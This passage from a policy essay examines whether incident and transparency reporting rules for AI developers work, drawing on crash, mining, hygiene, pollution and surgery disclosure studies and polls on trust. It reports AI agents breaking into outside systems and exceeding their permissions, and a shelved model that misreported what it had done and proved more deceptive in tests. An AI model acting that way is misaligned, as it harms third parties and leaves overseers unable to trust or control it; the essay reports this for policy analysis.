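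California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, not from Cruise. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for the incomplete reports and to accept closer supervision. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a further $500,000.

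NHTSA's penalty was for the reporting, regardless of who was to blame for the crash. It was more than the $1 million that California can seek for a single violation of SB 53. But officials had unusually good evidence, because the car had recorded video and more than one agency was asking about the same event. An AI agent's activity logs might provide similar evidence, if the developer keeps them and the agent has not altered them.

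In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for filing crash reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Anyone who used the published data in the meantime would have undercounted Tesla's recent crashes without knowing it.

### Why the crash counts cannot rank companies

When NHTSA first published its crash data for driver-assistance systems in June 2022, the figures looked like a ranking of carmakers, with Tesla first at 273 of the 392 crashes and Honda second at 90. Newspapers reported at the time that about 830,000 Teslas and six million Hondas on American roads had such systems. That works out to about 330 crashes per million cars for Tesla and 15 per million for Honda, which makes Tesla look 22 times worse.

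That figure is no safer to use than the first one, because it ignores how much each owner uses the system. Some drivers leave it on for a whole motorway journey and others hardly touch it. A fair comparison needs the miles that each company's cars drove with the system on, which the order does not require companies to report. Ideally it would also compare similar roads, since a mile in a crowded city offers more chances to crash than a mile on an empty motorway.

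Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they hear about. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while other makers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A maker that collects less data will report fewer crashes even if its cars are equally dangerous, so it would look safer in a ranking by count. NHTSA warns readers about both problems.

Under the 2025 amendment, some crashes no longer have to be reported, so a fall in reports after June 2025 would not prove that the cars had improved. Waymo voluntarily publishes the miles its robotaxis drive without anyone at the wheel, which lets researchers calculate its crash rate.

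NHTSA can still use the reports to find faults. Four crashes in glare and fog are worth investigating however many miles Teslas drive. Similarly, the first Cal OES summary could point to a kind of failure that developers should look for, but it will not show which developer is safest.

### A watchdog with two public documents

People outside government can also use what companies publish. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, did so in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI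 had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project compared the framework with the model's accompanying safety report and concluded that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

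OpenAI did not claim to have applied the safeguards. It said the framework required them only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had explained its interpretation in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

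OpenAI's answer also depends on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, as the company said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. The watchdog has the stronger argument here, because uncertainty about a dangerous ability is a reason to apply a safeguard. Whether OpenAI broke the law still depends on what the framework committed it to do.

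The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and has announced no finding since. The case leaves open who decides what an ambiguous framework means. A company's own rules do little to constrain it if it can decide what they mean in the same week it releases a model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rules earlier.

The group made another, simpler complaint in September. OpenAI had published a second document in May, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements. Under it, OpenAI would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the safety documents for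 GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations in the year.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had tested the new models under that framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger the Hugging Face breach had just illustrated. Anyone can check the September complaint by looking for the tiers in what OpenAI has published. If OpenAI assigned them privately, a court would have to decide whether it had promised to publish them.

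Both complaints needed only documents that OpenAI had published, with no incident report or source inside the company. Watchdogs can use practice reports this way, but it works best when a company has made a specific promise. Few of the first Hiroshima reports would give a watchdog much to compare, and a company that reads about the Midas Project's work may decide to promise less.

### The inquiries of 2026

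The Hugging Face breach led to several official inquiries, but only the European one is known to have followed a company's notice to the officials concerned.

| Who is asking | What they have done | Known starting point |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Opened an investigation of OpenAI | OpenAI's notice to the Office |
| Federal Trade Commission | Opened an industry-wide investigation and issued subpoenas | The breach, after OpenAI had made it public |
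| California's attorney general | Investigated, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI | The breach, then further incidents that OpenAI and others disclosed |
| Coalition of 15 states | Demanded transparency and the preservation of OpenAI's records | The breach |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Nothing made public suggests that it had an incident report to work from, and Cal OES had already decided that this breach did not require one.

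California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach in September. His office then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

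California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The first page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

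Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public in past publications by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments when it was not following its own policies. A company's description of its safety practices can thus become evidence in a deception case, even if the company never filed an incident report.

OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The number is hard to interpret alone, because "lost control" could cover both a break-in and an agent that strayed briefly outside its task.

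Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about. In the complaint, he describes its answers to the subpoenas as public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the company had briefed the office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state disputes the claim about severity, citing the Australian health statistics portal that an OpenAI agent hacked in June.

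A prosecutor with a subpoena and a formal investigation still had trouble getting a full account, so a four-item form is unlikely to have supplied one. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might, because each side in an American civil case can demand documents from the other. The public may never see those documents if the two sides settle before a trial.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta's office has also asked the public for information. People can therefore send a tip about a dangerous model to his office or to Cal OES, though Cal OES may choose not to read tips from the public.

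OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but he has sued only OpenAI. Part of his case comes from incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Officials can hardly ignore such disclosures, but a rival that did not disclose similar incidents would have given them less evidence.

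### What developers share with one another

Incident reports may be most useful to other developers, who can check their own systems for the same fault. Their main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

That agreement would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. It is unknown whether members warned one another about such behaviour before July, since the Future of Life Institute found the details of how companies carry out and use the agreement "unclear". Members have good reason for secrecy, because a list of unpatched weaknesses would help attackers. But it would do little harm for the Forum to publish the number of warnings its members exchange each year, or how many led a member to fix something.

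Public disclosures seem to reach competitors. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models after OpenAI's announcement in July. But journalists and officials were asking every developer about such incidents by then, so the timing alone does not prove that either company learned what to look for from OpenAI's account.

There is less evidence that companies read one another's Hiroshima reports. Some participants say they have learned from others' reports, but the benefits they described to the OECD come mostly from writing their own. The readers on public record are the OECD's analysts, who count the answers, and researchers such as Bogen and Ema and their colleagues, who study the scheme. Customers and competitors could read the reports on the OECD's site without leaving a trace, so the real audience may be larger.

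## Does reporting change what companies do?

Reporting can change a company even if nobody outside reads the report. For example, an employee who has to write down who can stop a launch may discover that nobody can. But a company can also complete the report without changing what it does.

Reporting could change what a company documents, what it does, or how many people are harmed, and none of these guarantees the others. Suppose the maker of the hospital's dosing tool has to publish an account of how it prevents wrong doses. It might only write down checks that its staff already make, or it might add a new one, such as holding back any unusually large dose until a doctor confirms it. The new check does little for patients if busy doctors confirm every dose without looking. Harm can also fall without any change in the company's practices, if hospitals read the account and stop using the tool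 for their frailest patients.

Almost all the evidence on AI concerns what companies publish, because outsiders can see that. Outsiders learn about internal procedures only from the company or from someone it gives access to, as Anthropic did with METR. Nobody has a reliable rate of AI harm to compare before and after a rule takes effect.

A change that comes after a rule may have other causes. If developers tested their models more in 2026 than in 2025, SB 53 might be the reason, but so might more dangerous models, lawsuits or demanding customers. Comparing them with similar companies that face the same pressures but not the rule helps to separate these causes. If both groups improve equally, the rule probably did little.

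There are few comparison groups for testing whether AI reporting rules change what companies do. Only a handful of companies train models above SB 53's computing threshold, and the law covers all of them that do business in California. The EU's duty for the most capable models began five months before SB 53 took effect, so the effects of the two laws are hard to separate. The Hiroshima framework accidentally created a comparison group by excluding organisations from countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria. But it received only 25 reports in its first year, all from volunteers, so the comparison would reveal little.

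### What Hiroshima participants say they gained

Participants in the Hiroshima framework describe changes inside their companies beyond the paperwork, such as clearer responsibilities. These accounts don't show that any company's products became safer.

The companies that volunteer may also be the ones that already manage risk well. When the Canadian software company OpenText (2026) joined in May, its chief executive called this "a natural extension" of work the company had done for 35 years. It had also been among the first to sign Canada's voluntary code on generative AI. Companies like to say in press releases that they have always been responsible, so this doesn't prove that nothing changed. But if the description is accurate, OpenText would compare well with a company that had not joined, regardless of the framework's effect. Salesforce was also a willing participant. Paula Goldman wrote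 for the OECD that it was one of the first companies to contribute and that it helped with version 2.0.

A fairer test would follow the same company over time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years, but the OECD rewrote the questions in between. For now, the 2026 reports are better evidence of how organisations describe their practice than of how they are "translating AI governance commitments into practice", as the OECD puts it. If a company ticks a box in 2027 that it left blank in 2026, readers will still have to ask whether it adopted the practice that year or had forgotten to report it in 2026.

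### Fuller frameworks, weaker promises

Legal duties seem to have had a clearer effect on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

The timing suggests that the laws played a part, and so does a change in Google's framework. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the framework came to include the risk of harmful manipulation, which the EU's code of practice also names. But the largest developers had published frameworks before any law required them, so the laws probably affected what the frameworks contain more than whether companies publish them.

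The longer documents did not always come with stronger procedures. The experts described the frameworks as having "weak teeth". xAI had set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but the experts found no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but they gave it less weight because the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

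Some companies also weakened their commitments even as they wrote more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stop at the same time, on terms everyone can verify.

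SB 53 may have contributed to this retreat. Under the law, a company could be sued for breaking a promise that once exposed it only to criticism, so its lawyers have a reason to remove the promise. Competition explains the retreat at least as well, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. The new conditions about competitors fit that explanation better, but the index can't show how much each cause mattered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the report as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

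The grades should be treated with some caution. They are averages of seven people's judgements, and the institute isn't a neutral observer because it exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Mistral, which came last, said the method did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, which may make them look worse than they are. The evidence for the withdrawn pledges is stronger because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

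### Three rounds of the transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few records of AI companies' openness over several years. Its researchers, mostly at American universities, check whether each developer discloses 100 items, including the size of its training data, its tests for risk and whether it reveals major security incidents. Two researchers separately score each item as one or zero, and the company can respond before they publish the total.

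| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 |

The average score fell sharply in the 2025 edition of the index, the latest, but the researchers had also made the test harder, so the drop may overstate any decline in openness. They kept nine of the 100 items unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. A developer could previously earn a point for a loose description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The index also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and all three scored below the average.

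To remove the effect of new companies, Wan and colleagues compared only the nine companies that they scored in both 2024 and 2025. Seven scored lower. The questions had also changed, so they looked for information that a company had disclosed and then stopped disclosing. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and no longer did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had given the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) and then withheld it. Meta released its Llama 4 model without the kind of technical report it had published for Llama 2. These are real losses, but they don't account for the full 17-point fall.

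The index also shows that asking for information can lead companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items, and some set up internal processes to do so. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers had to write. That gap overstates the effect of asking, because these companies were already somewhat more open. On six items that the researchers could check from public material for both groups, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

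Companies' willingness to take part can also fade quickly. Fourteen wrote reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy.

Wan and colleagues expected that a new EU requirement would make companies more open about training data, the subject on which companies disclose least. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, with extra time for older models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for these summaries about seven months later for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Four of the five they reviewed met the standard, including those from Hugging Face and a Swiss open-source project. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none.

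Small open-source teams managed to write a summary, so cost is unlikely to have stopped Google. But the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking this duty until August 2026, so Blankvoort and colleagues were testing compliance before there was a penalty. Repeating their search after that date would give some idea of how much the fines matter.

### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments pose a similar problem, because a company that keeps a promise may not publish evidence of it. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 items and searched for public evidence on each, up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%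 and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple signed only in July 2024.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company could score zero and still protect its weights, because companies had promised to secure them but not to publish how. Some also had few models of their own, and a company might have a good security reason to say little.

In 2025, the transparency index asked about the same subject, and eight of its 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft. Wan and colleagues credit the index for these disclosures because some of the companies published the information for it. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't show a trend, but they illustrate how a score can rise without better security if companies only describe what they were already doing.

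Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after making it, saying in particular what they did that they would not have done without it. Few companies would find that easy to answer, because some of the commitments described work that the leading developers already had good commercial reasons to do, such as testing a model before selling it.

### The model OpenAI shelved

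In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done or did more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The cancellation is better evidence of a change in company behavior than an addition to a safety framework, because it came at a cost to OpenAI's business.

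OpenAI's decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch is poor evidence that reporting changes what companies do. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests, and neither Rai nor Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* mentions a reporting duty. The incident rules probably did not apply to test results like these. SB 53 does require a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so OpenAI knew that outsiders would study anything it released. That may have influenced its managers, but there is no evidence that it did.

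Other pressures were more obvious, including the Hugging Face and Australian breaches and the California attorney general's investigation. A week before the cancellation, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving outside tools. Most of this pressure came from people learning about real incidents, so publicity may well have mattered, but much of that publicity came from voluntary disclosures and journalists rather than mandatory reports.

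### How a study of mines isolated the effect

No study of AI has separated the effect of a reporting rule from other changes at the time. Researchers in other fields have done this with varying success, and one of the clearer examples comes from American mining.

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. That July, Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public on a government website, so the law only put them where investors and senior executives would come across them.

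Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to do this with mines whose owners did not. The comparison matters because mines might have become safer after such a disaster with or without the new rule. Some invented round numbers show how it works:

| Injuries | Before the rule | After the rule |
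|---|---|---|
| Mines whose owners did not have to report | 100 | 90 |
| Mines whose owners had to report | 100 | 78 |

The top row suggests that injuries would have dropped to about 90 without the rule. The rule's own effect is therefore the difference between 90 and 78, a fall of about 13%, rather than the full 22% fall in the bottom row.

Christensen and colleagues estimated that reporting reduced injuries by 13%. Citations for breaking safety rules fell by 11%, and output per worker fell by about 0.9%. The lost output suggests that mines were working more carefully, because paperwork at head office should not slow down miners.

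The method assumes that both groups would have changed alike without the rule. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, so inspectors may have paid more attention to other listed companies afterwards. Mines also report their own injuries, and the rule gave some owners a new reason to leave a few out. But federal inspectors issue the citations, and those fell by nearly as much as reported injuries.

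### Clean kitchens and stolen data

A well-known study of restaurants illustrates the problem of a poorly matched comparison group. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. It also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. For years, supporters of disclosure cited this estimate as proof that a simple label could make people healthier.

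*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used better data to check the finding that Los Angeles's restaurant grades kept people out of hospital. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness in Los Angeles would have fallen afterwards anyway. The same method also found the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the evidence that they kept people out of hospital did not hold up.

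Data-breach laws are closer to AI incident reporting, since they require a company to admit a particular failure. California's took effect in 2003, and most other states followed over the next few years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the different start dates to compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

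The study's data came from complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. A letter about a breach might prompt more people to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. The study also can't show whether companies protected data better or whether customers, once warned, watched their bank accounts. AI incident reports sent in confidence to a state office could lead only to better protection by companies, because a person whose medical records an AI agent has copied can't take precautions based on a report they never see.

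### Factories that drop out of the count

Reported numbers can improve faster than the conditions they measure. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the United States set up the Toxics Release Inventory, which publishes how much of each listed chemical a factory releases. Reported releases fell by more than 40% in roughly the first decade.

Some of this was probably a real response to publicity. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first released the data. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

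A factory has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount in a year, for example 10,000 pounds of a solvent for cleaning. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds and releases 2,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but because it no longer has to report them, they appear to have fallen by 100%. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that up to 40% of the reported decline in releases in Massachusetts could come from factories dropping below the threshold. A factory can do this without cheating, for example by buying a slightly more efficient machine.

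*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reported emissions with readings from government air monitors. Large drops in reported emissions did not always match the monitor readings. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reported figures also differed from what accurate measurements would normally produce.

Incident reports under SB 53 could be misleading in similar ways. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so reports might fall only because more of the risky models are below the law's computing threshold. A developer can also have a clean record by luck, if its agents' break-ins happen to injure nobody.

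### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

A reporting rule can also change behaviour for the worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who doubted the adjustment could easily protect a good record by turning down the riskiest patients.

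*Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania about a published guide to heart surgeons' performance. Sixty-three per cent of the heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients in response to the guide, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for those patients. However, 87% of cardiologists said the guide had little or no influence on where they sent patients.

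*The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reached a more favourable view. Among older patients, deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally, and the study found no sign that patients were losing access to surgery. However, the death rate among surgical patients will also fall if surgeons stop operating on the sickest.

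In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards for heart surgery, with patients in other states. They included patients who did not have surgery. Patients were better matched to hospitals, but surgeons also shifted operations towards healthier people, costs rose, and sicker patients fared worse. They concluded that the report cards did harm overall, at least in the short run.

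If officials ranked AI developers by harmful incidents per user, a developer could improve its rank by refusing to sell to hospitals or by running fewer of the difficult tests in which models misbehave, much as a doctor can improve their results by turning away the sick. Hospitals might then buy from a less careful supplier, and developers would find fewer dangerous tendencies before release.

### What the measures have in common

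The schemes with some evidence of success published measures their audiences could easily understand, such as letter grades for diners and the number of safety citations at a mine for investors. These measures also described results, or at least conditions that an inspector had seen.

Tick boxes have made the Hiroshima framework simpler, but they show which procedures a company has, not how well they work. The public frameworks required by SB 53 are hard to compare because they are long and each company writes its own. The law's incident count will be simple but probably close to zero for every company. A more useful figure might be the number of times a developer's agents crossed a boundary per million hours of testing. Companies could then test more without looking worse, but someone would have to define a boundary the same way for all of them.

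### Readers who can do something

For a report to change what a company does, its readers must also be able to act on it. Investors can sell shares in a dangerous mine, and customers whose data has leaked can watch their accounts. For AI, business customers seem to be the most promising readers. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sold mainly to other businesses scored on average more than twice as high as companies that served both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and therefore asks more questions. The Hiroshima reports should suit these customers well, and a purchasing department that knew of them could require one from every supplier.

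SB 53 gives its most useful information to a small group of officials, who can pass it on but can't order a company to fix the problem. Some groups, such as the Midas Project, actively read its public documents. The effects of putting mine-safety records in financial reports suggest that investors are a neglected audience. If listed AI developers had to include critical safety incidents in their financial reports, shareholders would see them and executives would have to answer questions about them. The requirement would not cover private companies, and fear of a falling share price could make executives more reluctant to classify an event as an incident.

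### Checks on the numbers

Government inspectors graded the restaurants in Los Angeles and wrote the citations at the mines, but companies reported their own toxic releases, and the researchers found that some of those figures did not match monitor readings. Government inspections can also be unreliable. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections and found that in New York a restaurant's score was a poor predictor of its next one.

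The Hiroshima framework does not check whether answers are true. SB 53 has only a weak check, because the attorney general first needs a reason to suspect that a statement is false. Bommasani and colleagues found support for independent checks in the history of consumer products and energy.

They argue that the science of AI is too immature for them to rely on controlled studies like the one on mines, and that policymakers should also use history, simulations and expert analysis. That is a fair reason to begin without waiting for proof. California could still make proof easier to get later, for instance by recording from the start how often each developer tests its agents, so that researchers have a baseline when the rules change.

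## Does reporting earn public trust?

Supporters also expect reporting to build public trust in AI companies. The OECD wrote of the first Hiroshima reports that organisations "build public trust" by voluntarily disclosing their practices. Reuters (2025) quotes the OECD's Jerry Sheehan as calling greater transparency "key to building trust in artificial intelligence". When the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, it held a panel on how common reporting practices could strengthen public confidence in AI. The OECD says leading AI companies increasingly agree that sharing information about risk builds trust, but those companies are poorly placed to know whether sharing it has made the public trust them more.

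In August 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust", with causes going back decades. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that he doubted any publicity campaign could change that view, and named "actually curing cancer" as one of the few things that might. If Amodei is right, people will judge AI companies by what they do, and a report helps only if it gives good evidence of their conduct.

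### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. A company is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable, whether or not people trust it. O'Neill thinks the aim should be for people to trust trustworthy companies and withhold trust from the rest, because simply increasing trust may lead people to trust companies that do not deserve it. She also doubted that openness alone would achieve this, since an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people.

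Suppose two companies sell dosing tools to hospitals, and half of hospital pharmacists trust each company. Both then publish their incident records, which show that the first company caught and fixed a few errors, while the second let the same error happen four times. Trust in the first rises to 70% and trust in the second falls to 30%. Average trust is still 50%, so a poll about "AI companies" would show no change, although the pharmacists now know which tool to buy. If trust in both companies had risen to 70%, reporting would look like a success in the poll, but more hospitals would be buying a dangerous tool.

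A fall in trust after an honest report can mean that the report worked. When OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it gave people a good reason to think less of its test security and, arguably, a small reason to think better of its honesty. A single survey question about trust in the company can't separate these two judgments.

Public trust can also be too low. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* reports that about 88% of scientists in one survey considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of Americans who agreed had fallen to 27% by 2020.

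### What polls find about AI companies

Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and that has not yet changed as companies have published more. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Eight per cent had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none. That last figure was also 59% in August 2024, before the first Hiroshima reports and SB 53. This is weak evidence that reporting does not build trust, because few people are likely to have read the new documents and other news about AI may have cancelled out their effect.

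Gallup and Bentley University ask a broader question: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). Gallup (2025) found that 31% of 3,007 adults trusted businesses a lot or some in May 2025, up from 21% in 2023. The figure then fell to 27% (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But "businesses" includes any bank or shop that uses AI, so the question measures trust in AI developers only indirectly.

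Polls in September 2026, after most of the summer's incidents had become public, also found doubts about the developers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that people tended not to think AI companies would manage AI responsibly on their own. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

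These polls cover only the United States. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still draws on these results, but the survey is too old to show any effect of the reporting schemes.

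### Support for disclosure rules

Far more people support making companies report than trust the companies. In June 2026, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about three possible rules for the most powerful AI systems or for systems that pose a risk:

| Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Companies must publicly disclose the results of safety tests | 89% |
| Independent evaluators must review systems before deployment | 89% |
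| The federal government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 81% |

The results probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. The published answers run from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose" with no category for the undecided, and the questions did not mention cost, trade secrets or the risk of helping attackers. The first rule concerns test results, and Verasight did not ask whether companies should have to report incidents to an authority.

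Other polls had similar results. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 75% of respondents thought businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, according to TechSpot.

People may support a reporting rule because they distrust AI companies, so their support does not show that the rule would increase trust. Verasight also asked about regulations that AI companies had proposed, and 43% of respondents thought these were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public. Some people would probably be just as suspicious of a voluntary report based on a questionnaire that AI companies had helped to draft.

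### Before and after the summer of 2026

The disclosures of summer 2026 gave pollsters an unusual opportunity, because people learned within weeks that models from several companies had broken into outside systems. The ideal poll would have asked similar people the same question about AI companies just before and just after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

Three polls came close enough to be worth comparing: the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026); a survey led by Rutgers researchers, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*; and the Reuters/Ipsos series.

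| Poll | When | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
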